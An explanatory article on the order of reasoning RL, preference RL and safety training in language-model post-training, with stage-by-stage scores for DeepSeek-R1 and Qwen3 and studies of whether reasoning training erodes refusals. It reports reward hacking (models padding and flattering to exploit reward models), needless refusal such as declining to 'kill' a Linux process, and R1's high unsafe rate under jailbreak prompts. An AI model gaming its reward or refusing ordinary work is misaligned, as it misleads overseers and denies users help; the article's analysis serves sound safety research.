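# Ordering reasoning RL, preference training and safety training in language-model post-training

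## The training stages, their rewards and what it means to order them

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question about the capital of France, for example, it might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into a usable assistant.

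OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system whose method ChatGPT inherited, learned first from roughly 10,000 example answers. OpenAI then trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning (RL). The order of the stages was obvious at the time because there was only one reward. By the end of 2024, developers were also running RL on problems with checkable answers, and many added a reward for safety. A developer with three rewards has to decide whether to train on them together or one at a time, and in what order. Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on this.

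### Imitation, then reward

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate written example responses. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, except that only the response tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions. SFT teaches the question-and-answer format and a base of skills.

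In RL, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This requires a way to score responses, but no one has to write example responses for the model to learn from. The stages differ mostly in where the score comes from.

Reasoning RL, also known as RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), scores responses by checking whether they are correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's first widely used reasoning model, describes the simplest version, in which a maths response earns 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the training system runs the program against test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because their correctness was too hard to determine automatically at the time.

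Preference RL, originally called RL from human feedback (RLHF), is used for tasks that have no answer key. Its reward comes from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of responses to predict which one people or other judges prefer. The judge can be a language model. DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, and kept the roughly 66,000 pairs with a clear average winner. Because the score is only a prediction of approval, a model in training can raise it by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Lambert lists the usual symptoms as padding, flattery and confident phrasing that adds no help.

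Safety RL penalises harmful responses. DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. A model can satisfy such a reward by refusing everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, raises this risk about its own safety-only reward. Lambert reproduces an earlier example of needless refusal, in which a chat model would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, saying that it is unethical to harm processes.

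Better designs therefore reward helpfulness too. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) gives unsafe content zero reward however helpful it is, and gives little to a safe but useless reply. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) instead gives 1.5 points for a safe response to a harmful prompt. On prompts that are merely sensitive, it gives only 0.5 for safety and the other 1.0 for complying. All of these rewards depend on a classifier's judgement, so safety RL shares preference RL's weakness of having no ground truth to check against.

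Many pipelines include safety training in general RL instead of giving it a separate stage. General RL is a late stage that mixes preference, instruction-following, format and sometimes safety rewards over a broad range of prompts.

### GRPO, the KL penalty and policy entropy

Most of the pipelines in this literature use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each prompt the model writes a group of G responses, and the reward function gives them scores r_1 to r_G. Each response then receives an advantage:

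A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose the model writes 16 responses to a maths problem, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, and four are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, while a clipping rule limits the size of each update. If only one of the 16 responses is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a correct response counts for more when it is rarer. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal.

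Scaling rewards within each prompt's group puts a 0-or-1 maths reward and a reward model's score on its own scale into the same units. This makes it easy, at least arithmetically, to mix both kinds of prompt in one batch.

Left alone, RL can pull a model a long way from where it began. The KL penalty discourages this. Training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model under training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from some earlier point. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the model's own responses, of log π(response) − log π_ref(response). It grows when the model favours text that the reference model would have found improbable. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

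The effect of stage order depends partly on which copy of the model the KL penalty uses as its reference. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, reset the reference between stages when training on one domain after another and keep it fixed at the starting model when mixing domains, which they describe as standard practice. After a reset, the penalty holds the model near the result of the previous stage, but only on the new stage's prompts, so it doesn't directly protect maths ability during a stage that contains no maths. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, a set of answers to students, agrees that reasoning RL often omits the penalty because the model can't over-optimise a checked answer in the way it can over-optimise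 a proxy reward.

Policy entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

summed over the vocabulary. If two tokens are equally likely and nothing else is possible, H is 0.69. At 95% and 5% it is 0.20. Low entropy means that the model samples nearly the same response every time, and under GRPO a group of near-identical responses earns near-identical rewards, which leaves little to learn from. RL tends to push in this direction by itself, since reinforcing the winners concentrates the probabilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, logs a search agent whose entropy slid from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which point it had stopped exploring. More entropy is not always better, though. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which responses become so random that noise swamps the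 learning signal.

The direction of drift also depends on the reward. Cai and colleagues found that entropy usually falls during maths training and rises during chat training. If that holds widely, a stage that follows maths training starts from a quite different model than one that follows chat training.

### Three shapes of pipeline

A sequential pipeline trains on one kind of reward after another, with each stage starting from the previous stage's model. It has two main versions. Reasoning-first pipelines run RL on checkable problems and then train on preferences and general behaviour, as DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 did in the first half of 2025. Preference-first pipelines reverse this order. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, is an early example, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade is a later one. A mixed run instead uses a single RL stage whose batches contain prompts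 from all domains, each with its own reward. DeepSeek switched to a mixed run with DeepSeek-V3.2.

Few real pipelines fit one category exactly. DeepSeek-R1's second RL stage kept its maths and code problems while adding general ones, so it was a mixed run inside a reasoning-first pipeline. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combines domains that do not conflict into a shared stage. It calls the best order "not a universal constant" and reports that NVIDIA changed its earlier order because the newer model behaved differently in training.

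SFT often sits between RL stages, which complicates the word "sequential". In DeepSeek-R1, the SFT stage between the two RL stages started again from the base model and trained it on text generated by the model from the first RL stage, along with other data. The later stages therefore used that model's output but not its weights.

Large developers also train several specialist models in parallel and then merge them, a pattern Lambert describes as emerging. They merge them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and learns from the teachers' token probabilities on that text. No specialist is trained on another's rewards, so developers have fewer decisions to make about order, but they must decide how to merge the specialists.

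### Forgetting and rigidity

Researchers can test claims about the order of training stages by measuring forgetting and rigidity. Forgetting is a decline in an ability or behaviour trained earlier, caused by later training on something else. Rigidity is the limit an earlier stage places on how much the model can learn in a later one. Both are differences in score between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The numbers below are invented.

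| Checkpoint | Maths score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 40 | 50 |
| After SFT, then reasoning RL | 70 | 52 |
| After SFT, then reasoning RL, then preference RL | 64 | 75 |
| After SFT, then preference RL only | 41 | 82 |

The preference stage lowered the maths score from 70 to 64, so forgetting is 6 points. It brought the chat score to 75, but the same training reached 82 without an earlier reasoning stage, so rigidity is 7 points. The finished model still scores far higher than the SFT model on both tests, so someone who saw only the first and third rows would suspect neither problem.

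Any report that gives scores after each stage has enough data to measure forgetting. Measuring rigidity also requires the run in the last row, which skips a stage and produces a model nobody intends to release. This control run is expensive at full scale, so evidence on rigidity comes mostly from small research models.

Real differences can be much larger than the invented ones. *ACLArena* (2026) trained a model on maths, search, e-commerce and instruction following, in that order. The e-commerce stage cut its score on a maths contest from 23.33 to 6.04 and its score on a search-based question set from 45.2 to 14.6. The instruction-following stage then raised the search score to 33.5. This rebound suggests that the model still had some of the lost skill, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the skill was erased. Forgetting isn't inevitable either. *Can RL Improve Generalization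 of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents on one environment after another and found little forgetting, with final results about level with joint training.

How much a stage disturbs earlier skills depends on the type of training as well as the subject. Lambert reviews several studies in which RL disturbed them less than SFT did. In one, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, forgetting closely tracked how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL on the new task (R² of 0.96). RL moved the model less because it trains on text the model already tends to produce. If this is right, an SFT stage placed between two RL stages could do more damage than either RL stage.

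### What the benchmarks measure

The same few tests recur in nearly every report on the subject.

| Benchmark | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | Competition maths for US high-school students | Final number right or wrong |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming problems | Program passes the tests or fails |
| IFEval | Prompts with explicit demands on format, such as a word limit | Rules checked by software |
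| ArenaHard, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Open-ended user requests | A language model picks the better of two responses |
| Harmful-request tests | Dangerous requests, sometimes disguised to get past refusals | Share of responses judged safe |

AIME and LiveCodeBench measure something close to what reasoning RL rewards. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. DeepSeek averaged scores over 64 attempts at each problem, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from the small number of problems. IFEval tests whether a response follows stated constraints, so a wrong or dull response can still pass. ArenaHard and AlpacaEval resemble the preference reward, including its bias toward longer responses. To limit this bias, AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts its win rate for length, and DeepSeek showed the judge only the final summary of each response. Harmful-request tests need a companion set of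 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise score perfectly.

Preference scores and safety scores measure different things, although both are often called "alignment" scores. ArenaHard measures which response a judge prefers on ordinary requests, and tests almost nothing about how the model responds when someone asks for a weapon. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the finished model scored 92.3 on ArenaHard, against 80.4 for OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, but DeepSeek's own safety evaluation rated the two models' safety as comparable and moderate. A 15-point gain on ArenaHard therefore doesn't show that a training stage made a model safer, and a later stage that leaves the score unchanged may still have weakened the model's refusals.

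### Why order could matter

Because no training follows the last stage, the released model keeps both the damage that stage does and what it teaches. This favours ending with the behaviour that a developer most needs to preserve, which for a public chatbot might well be safety or general manners. NVIDIA used similar reasoning in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, where it chose the order mainly to limit forgetting, by asking which skills serve as foundations and which are specialised refinements.

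Earlier stages affect what later ones can reinforce, because RL can only reinforce responses that the model samples. A stage that leaves entropy low narrows the range of those responses, which is how Cai and colleagues explain rigidity. They recommend training first on the domains that keep entropy high, which in their experiments meant chat before maths. This conflicts with the DeepSeek-R1 order. Order can also matter within reasoning RL. *When Domains Interact* (2026) tried all six orders of three reasoning domains and found that maths before science consistently beat science before maths. Testing every order becomes less practical as domains are added, since five domains would have 120 orders.

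The rewards also differ in how long a model can train on them before quality suffers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its pure reasoning-RL model, for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards. In the second RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure led to reward hacking, in which the score rises but quality does not. In one DeepSeek run, the preference reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This is a good reason to keep preference training short but a weaker reason to put it last, since a short stage can also come early. Putting it last for this reason makes sense only if thousands of steps of reasoning RL would erode what a short preference stage had taught, and developers who put preference training first assume that they would not.

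## Reasoning RL first in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, January to May 2025

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen3 at the end of April. Both companies ran reasoning RL before more general training stages and published scores for intermediate checkpoints. The scores show how maths and coding ability changed during the later stages, but neither company ran the same stages in a different order for comparison.

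### DeepSeek-R1's four stages

DeepSeek had already trained R1-Zero by applying reasoning RL directly to the base model. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, gave final answers with no explanation, and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. With R1, DeepSeek tried to keep the reasoning ability and fix these problems.

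The first stage is a short round of SFT that DeepSeek calls a cold start. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's solutions to several thousand problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational, first-person style, a language model rewrote more the same way, and annotators checked its output. DeepSeek did this mainly to improve the product. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that users find first-person reasoning more engaging, but warns that it may also lead them to trust the model too much. Training the base model on these examples produced a checkpoint called Dev1.

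The second stage is reasoning RL on roughly 80,000 problems in maths, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language, so even this stage did not train on correctness alone. When DeepSeek tried the language reward on a smaller model, maths scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer to read reasoning in one language. The checkpoint after this stage is Dev2.

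For the third stage, DeepSeek used rejection sampling, generating several responses to each problem with Dev2 and keeping only the correct ones. After further filtering to remove reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read, this produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 general examples, covering writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering, some of them from the SFT data for its earlier model DeepSeek-V3. It then trained the original base model, rather than Dev2, on the full set of roughly 800,000 examples to produce Dev3. The general examples are short, making up 22% of the set but only about 6% of its tokens.

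The last stage is a second round of RL, with the reward

R = R_reasoning + R_general + R_language

R_reasoning is the rule-based reward for correctness, R_general is a reward model's score plus a reward for correct format, and R_language is the language-consistency reward. The sum describes a whole batch, since no single response receives every term. A response to a maths problem receives the rule-based reward, while a response to a general prompt is scored by either the helpfulness or the safety reward model, depending on the prompt's dataset. DeepSeek had the helpfulness model score only the final summary of a response, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety model scores the reasoning too, because harmful content can appear there.

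The first 1,300 of the stage's 1,700 steps continued the reasoning RL, and only the last 400 added general prompts and reward-model scores. If each step used 32 questions, as in the first RL stage, those 400 steps covered 12,800 prompts, including some maths and code, and so left out most of DeepSeek's 66,000 or more general prompts.

DeepSeek did not include a preference-only stage in R1's training, so R1 provides limited evidence about the damage such a stage would do.

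### What each stage changed

DeepSeek tested every checkpoint on the same benchmarks. In the table, Aider tests code editing in several programming languages, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and CNMO is a Chinese maths olympiad.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 (cold start) | Dev2 (reasoning RL) | Dev3 (SFT on 800,000) | R1 (second RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
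| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

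Dev1 is the base model trained on a few thousand cold-start examples. It follows instructions much better than R1-Zero but is much worse at maths, scoring 59.0 on AIME compared with 77.9. This gap is not evidence of forgetting, because Dev1 did not start from R1-Zero's weights. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small size of the cold-start dataset.

Reasoning RL, the stage between Dev1 and Dev2, then produced 15.0 of the 20.8 points that R1 gained on the AIME maths benchmark after the cold start. It also raised the score on LiveCodeBench's hardest problems from 23.2 to 30.4. It did little for preference scores overall, as AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points, ArenaHard fell by 3.8, and IFEval barely moved.

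Dev3 is the most surprising checkpoint because it scored 78.1 on AIME, against Dev2's 74.0, without any RL of its own. The difference is little more than one problem out of 30, which is too small to show that Dev3 is better at math. But the base model clearly picked up Dev2's ability from Dev2's written solutions, with little loss. The Aider score rose by 19 points in this stage, probably because of the software engineering examples. The score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, fell from 91.9 to 86.4, then returned to 91.8 after the second RL stage.

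In contrast to the first RL stage, the second improved preference benchmarks far more than AIME. ArenaHard rose by 16.7 points and AlpacaEval by 25.5, while AIME rose by 1.7. Every maths and coding score DeepSeek reports went up in this stage. DeepSeek describes these gains as marginal and attributes this to the extensive reasoning RL in earlier stages, though a rise of 283 points on Codeforces seems more than marginal.

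The final scores can't rule out that preference training harmed reasoning, because DeepSeek published no checkpoint from step 1,300, just before it added the preference rewards. The preference steps may have reversed some of the gains from the preceding 1,300 steps of reasoning RL. The mixed run also kept maths and code in its batches, so the model continued to train on both.

The ArenaHard gain should also be discounted, because DeepSeek built the training pairs for its helpfulness reward model by having DeepSeek-V3 judge responses with ArenaHard's own prompt format. The reward model therefore learned to predict something close to what the benchmark measures. Human votes on the finished model provide a partial check. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous responses, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model on 24 January 2025, in a ranking that adjusts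 for length and formatting. But users never voted on Dev3, so there is no human estimate of what the last stage added.

R1 still trails R1-Zero on two tests, by 4.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 9.3 on CNMO. One possible reason is that the readable style of the cold start limited what the model could learn from later RL, which would be an instance of rigidity. Another is that R1 had less training, with 41,000 GPU hours compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. DeepSeek's results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

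### Why preference rewards got only 400 steps

DeepSeek set the limit because of reward hacking, citing the run in which the helpfulness reward rose while the Codeforces score fell. The reward model's design helps explain this result. All of its training pairs came from prompts that involve no reasoning problem, and during RL it scores only the summary at the end of a response, so it cannot check whether a program runs. If a change in the language model's behaviour makes its summaries more appealing and its programs less reliable, the helpfulness reward rises, and only the rule-based reward on coding prompts can counteract the change.

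There is less evidence for the figure of 400 steps. DeepSeek did not publish results for a shorter or longer preference phase, or describe what else was in the batches of the run that went wrong. The number is best read as a practical limit for one reward model in early 2025. A reward model with fewer biases might support longer training. DeepSeek applied the same caution more widely. For tasks without a reliable reward, it relied on human-annotated SFT data and ran RL for only hundreds of steps.

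DeepSeek counts its roughly 12,000 safety prompts as general data, so the safety reward would also have entered only in the last 400 steps. It would have shared those steps with helpfulness, maths, code, science and logic.

### Safety results for the finished R1

DeepSeek published an extensive safety evaluation of the finished R1 but no safety scores for Dev1, Dev2 or Dev3, so the results cannot show which stage made R1 safer or less safe. The closest comparison is DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but different post-training.

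For the main test, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English about discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethical problems. GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or refused. DeepSeek then repeated the test with the questions attached to jailbreak instructions, which are designed to get past a model's refusals. The instructions came from a collection of 2,232.

| Model | Unsafe responses to direct questions (%) | Unsafe responses under jailbreaks (%) |
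|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with external filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |

DeepSeek's conclusion that R1 is about as safe overall as GPT-4o fits the results for direct questions but not for jailbreaks, where R1 gave an unsafe response 86% of the time and refused less than 2% of the time. The figures for other companies' models include any filters those companies run, which makes the models look safer than they are alone. DeepSeek-V3's figure includes no such filtering, and its unsafe response rate was still less than half of R1's.

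The external filter in the last row checks conversations against a list of keywords and sends suspicious ones to DeepSeek-V3 for review. It cut unsafe responses under jailbreaks to 4.3%, but with the filter on, 87.3% of responses were refusals. The filter runs on DeepSeek's own service, so someone who downloads R1's weights gets the model in the first row unless they build their own filter.

On six public safety benchmarks, R1 without the filter averaged 85.9 points and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 91.5. Nearly all of that gap came from HarmBench, where R1 scored 35.0 and DeepSeek-V3 67.0. DeepSeek attributed R1's failures there largely to copyright, such as writing out song lyrics on request. When DeepSeek scored only the final answers, R1's HarmBench score rose to 58.0. Much of the unsafe text was evidently in the reasoning, even though the safety reward model's input had included the reasoning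 during training.

R1's jailbreak results are weak evidence that reasoning RL damaged its safety, because the model had little safety training to lose. Both SFT stages began from the base model, and DeepSeek added the safety reward only at the end. Too little safety training would explain the results equally well, and DeepSeek ran no experiment that could distinguish the two explanations.

### Qwen3's four stages

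Alibaba designed Qwen3's post-training pipeline to produce a single model that could either reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly (non-thinking mode). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages. Only the two flagship models, with 235 billion and 32 billion parameters, went through all of them.

The first stage is again a cold start. The Qwen team collected maths, code, logic and science problems with verified answers, and removed any that an older model could solve without step-by-step reasoning. QwQ-32B, Alibaba's previous reasoning model, wrote the solutions, and the team filtered out those with wrong answers, heavy repetition or obvious guesswork. The team used few examples and few training steps so that the model would learn the pattern of long reasoning without limiting what RL could do next.

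Reasoning RL came next, using GRPO on only 3,995 problems, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek used. The team chose problems that the cold-start model had not seen, that were as hard as possible while still learnable, and that covered many subfields. Over 170 steps, the 235B model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1. The team also kept policy entropy level or slowly rising to keep training stable. This control may also have helped the later RL stage.

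The third stage, thinking-mode fusion, is SFT on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples. A flag in the user's message sets the mode, and in non-thinking examples the space for reasoning is empty. The non-thinking examples cover coding, maths, instruction following, translation, creative writing and role-play. The Qwen team started this stage from the weights that reasoning RL had produced, whereas DeepSeek had gone back to the base model for its large SFT stage. This avoided teaching reasoning again but risked weakening what the model had learned through RL.

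To limit the risk, the team took the thinking examples from the model itself. The model that came out of reasoning RL answered the first stage's problems again, and rejection sampling picked out the responses worth keeping. A little algebra shows why such examples disturb a model less than someone else's solutions would. SFT follows the gradient of log π(y), the log-probability of each example response y. If the examples are the model's own unfiltered samples, that gradient averages to zero:

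E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

Individual examples still push the model in various directions, but the pushes cancel out. If only correct samples remain, the average becomes

E[∇ log π(y) | y is correct] = ∇ log P(correct)

where P(correct) is the model's chance of solving the problem. The update then makes correct solutions more likely, which is also what reasoning RL does with a reward of 1 or 0. Solutions by another model would pull Qwen3 towards that model's wording and methods, whether or not they helped. The equations hold exactly only at the start of the stage, because the examples stay fixed while the model changes. They also say nothing about the non-thinking half of the data, which can still do damage.

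This protection fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that a model forgets more the further it moves from its starting point. The Qwen3 team did not report a run with thinking examples from another source, so it is unknown how much the protection helped.

Qwen3's last stage is general RL on more than 20 tasks, covering instruction following, output format, open-ended preferences, tool use and specialised work such as answering from retrieved documents. Depending on the task, the reward comes from fixed rules, a language model that compares the response with a reference answer, or a reward model trained on human preferences. The team names no safety task in this stage and lists no safety benchmark in its evaluation, so Qwen3 adds no evidence on safety and training order.

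The smaller Qwen3 models, which make up most of the family, skipped this sequence. They learned from the two flagships by distillation, first from the flagships' written responses and then by on-policy distillation, so the order of the RL stages affected them only through the flagships. In a test on maths and code with the 8B model, on-policy distillation scored 74.4 on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU hours, while RL from the same starting point scored 67.6 after 17,920.

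### What the later stages cost Qwen3-32B

The Qwen team tested the 32B model after reasoning RL, after fusion and after general RL. These are its scores in thinking mode. CounterFactQA and ToolUse are Alibaba's own tests, and CounterFactQA uses questions with false premises.

| Test | After reasoning RL | After fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
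| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

General RL raised scores by 15.1 points on ToolUse, 6.8 on CounterFactQA, 6.6 on IFEval and 4.4 on ArenaHard. It also made switching between modes more reliable, with the score on a test that changes the mode flag at random during a conversation rising from 88.7 to 98.9. Scores fell by 0.5 points on AIME and 1.5 on LiveCodeBench during the same stage.

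Most of the drop in maths scores came earlier, during fusion, which is SFT. AIME fell by 2.4 points between reasoning RL and the finished model, 1.9 of them during fusion. The loss on LiveCodeBench was more even, with 1.2 points in fusion and 1.5 in general RL. So the self-generated examples did not fully protect reasoning, at least in this model.

All of these losses are small, and the total fall on AIME is less than one problem out of 30. The Qwen team averaged 64 attempts at each problem, but each score still has a sampling error of up to 0.9 points, so the 0.5-point loss in general RL could easily be chance. The 235B model's AIME 2024 score rose from 85.1 at the end of reasoning RL to 85.7 in the finished model, though the team may have used different test settings for the two figures.

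The team conjectures that training on a broader range of tasks compromised the model's specialised ability on hard problems. It accepted this loss to make the model more versatile. Given the numbers, this seems a reasonable choice for a general-purpose assistant, though a developer who cared only about competition maths would have stopped after the second stage.

The scores in non-thinking mode fit the conjecture less well. General RL raised AIME from 28.5 to 31.0 and GPQA Diamond from 50.4 to 54.6 in that mode, whereas both modes should have suffered if broad training simply crowded out maths. The table doesn't show why the modes differ. General RL may disturb long chains of reasoning in particular, or thinking mode may already have been so close to its limit that any further training was more likely to hurt than help.

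Qwen3's maths and code performance in thinking mode may also have slipped during general RL because training no longer included enough practice on those tasks. R1's final RL stage kept maths and code in its batches, and performance on both improved. The Qwen team does not list either among the aims of its general RL stage. However, the two models differ in size, base model and rewards, and the Qwen3 stage covered more than 20 tasks, some of which may have included maths without appearing in the summary.

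Qwen3-32B scored 86.8 on ArenaHard before general RL, while R1's Dev2 scored 73.2 at the same point in its pipeline. Reasoning RL alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since DeepSeek's first RL stage lowered the ArenaHard score. In its cold start, Qwen3 imitated solutions from QwQ-32B, which scores 89.5 on the same test. Qwen3 probably picked up some of QwQ-32B's polish from those solutions, in which case preference training had influenced Qwen3 before its first RL step.

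### The split into two models

Alibaba gave up the two-mode design within three months. ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* reports that on 21 July 2025 the company announced it would train separate models for direct answers and for reasoning, because this gave better quality. The first was a 235B "Instruct" model with no thinking mode, and a "Thinking" counterpart followed. Alibaba split the 30B model in the same way at the end of the month (Willison, 2025, *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*).

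The reasons for keeping the models separate were partly commercial. Junyang Lin, who had led the Qwen team, wrote in *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking* that many customers wanted cheap, fast and predictable answers for large batches of work, and gained little from a merged model. Separate models also let each team solve its own data and training problems more cleanly. The newsletter Interconnects similarly argued that the convenience of deploying a merged model didn't justify the difficulty of training one.

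The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on a hybrid model from other developers, supports the claim that mixing the modes is difficult. It describes the outcome as highly sensitive to the ratio of reasoning to non-reasoning examples. The model's developers avoided searching over ratios by training two SFT models, averaging their weights and then training the merged model on prompts with a response in each mode.

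*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) ran a more controlled test, training three models from the same base on 80,000 examples each: one with thinking data, one with non-thinking data and one with both. The hybrid was as good as the pure thinking model in thinking mode. In non-thinking mode it was more accurate than the pure non-thinking model, but its responses were much longer. The experiment used only SFT, so it does not show how fusion affects a model that has just been through reasoning RL.

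The new Qwen models scored better. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) tested AI agents on business tasks and found that the original 235B model in non-thinking mode did worse than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older and smaller Alibaba model, while the July Instruct version came first overall. According to Qwen's model card, the 235B Thinking model improved in reasoning, instruction following and alignment with human preferences. But the card also describes three months of further work on scaling up the model's thinking, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the split.

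In at least one case, the split also left reasoning habits in a model meant to answer directly. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model sold as non-thinking, and found that it wrote almost 10,000 tokens per AIME problem, with frequent signs of self-correction, and solved 63% of the problems.

The split is only weak evidence about the order of training. It removed the need for the fusion stage, where most of Qwen3-32B's drop on AIME had occurred. The thinking-only model improved on both reasoning and preferences, which is consistent with fusion having hurt performance. But Alibaba did not publish stage-by-stage scores for the July models. Separating the two response modes also doesn't settle whether reasoning or preference RL should come first, because a thinking-only model still needs both kinds of training, in some order or at once.

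## Whether reasoning RL erases earlier safety training, studied from 2025 onward

DeepSeek-R1 can't show whether reasoning RL damages safety training, because it had so little safety training beforehand. A better test takes an instruct model, already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and compares its responses to such requests before and after reasoning training. Several research groups have run such tests since 2025. Reasoning SFT often severely damaged safety. Reasoning RL usually did much less damage, but search agents became markedly less safe in some conditions.

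If refusals survive reasoning RL, a developer can teach them before it. Otherwise, safety training has to run alongside reasoning RL or after it.

### Harmful responses before and after training

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They compared each of eight models, six trained with reasoning RL and two with reasoning SFT, with the model it was trained from. Each model answered 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets, 1,000 of them from BeaverTails. One automatic grader scored each response from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and another, the HarmBench classifier, labelled it harmful or not. Because both models in a pair answered the same prompts, differences in prompt difficulty cancel out.

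After RL, the average harmfulness score changed by −0.019 (95% confidence interval −0.040 to 0.006) and the share of harmful responses by −3.2 percentage points (−4.1 to −2.3). After SFT, the score rose by 0.828 (0.784 to 0.871) and the share by 24.8 points (22.7 to 26.7). Cho and colleagues tested only for an increase in harm, and found a highly significant increase for SFT and none for RL. They conclude that RL leaves safety essentially unchanged.

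The RL average covers six pairs, but only three started from instruct models. The other three started from base models, which had no comparable safety training to lose. The table gives the HarmBench results for each pair, calculated from the published rates for the five datasets.

| Starting model | Reasoning training | Harmful before (%) | Harmful after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.5 | 15.2 |
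| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on maths | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on maths | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RL on maths | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RL on maths, GRPO | 59.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RL on maths, REINFORCE++ | 59.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 |

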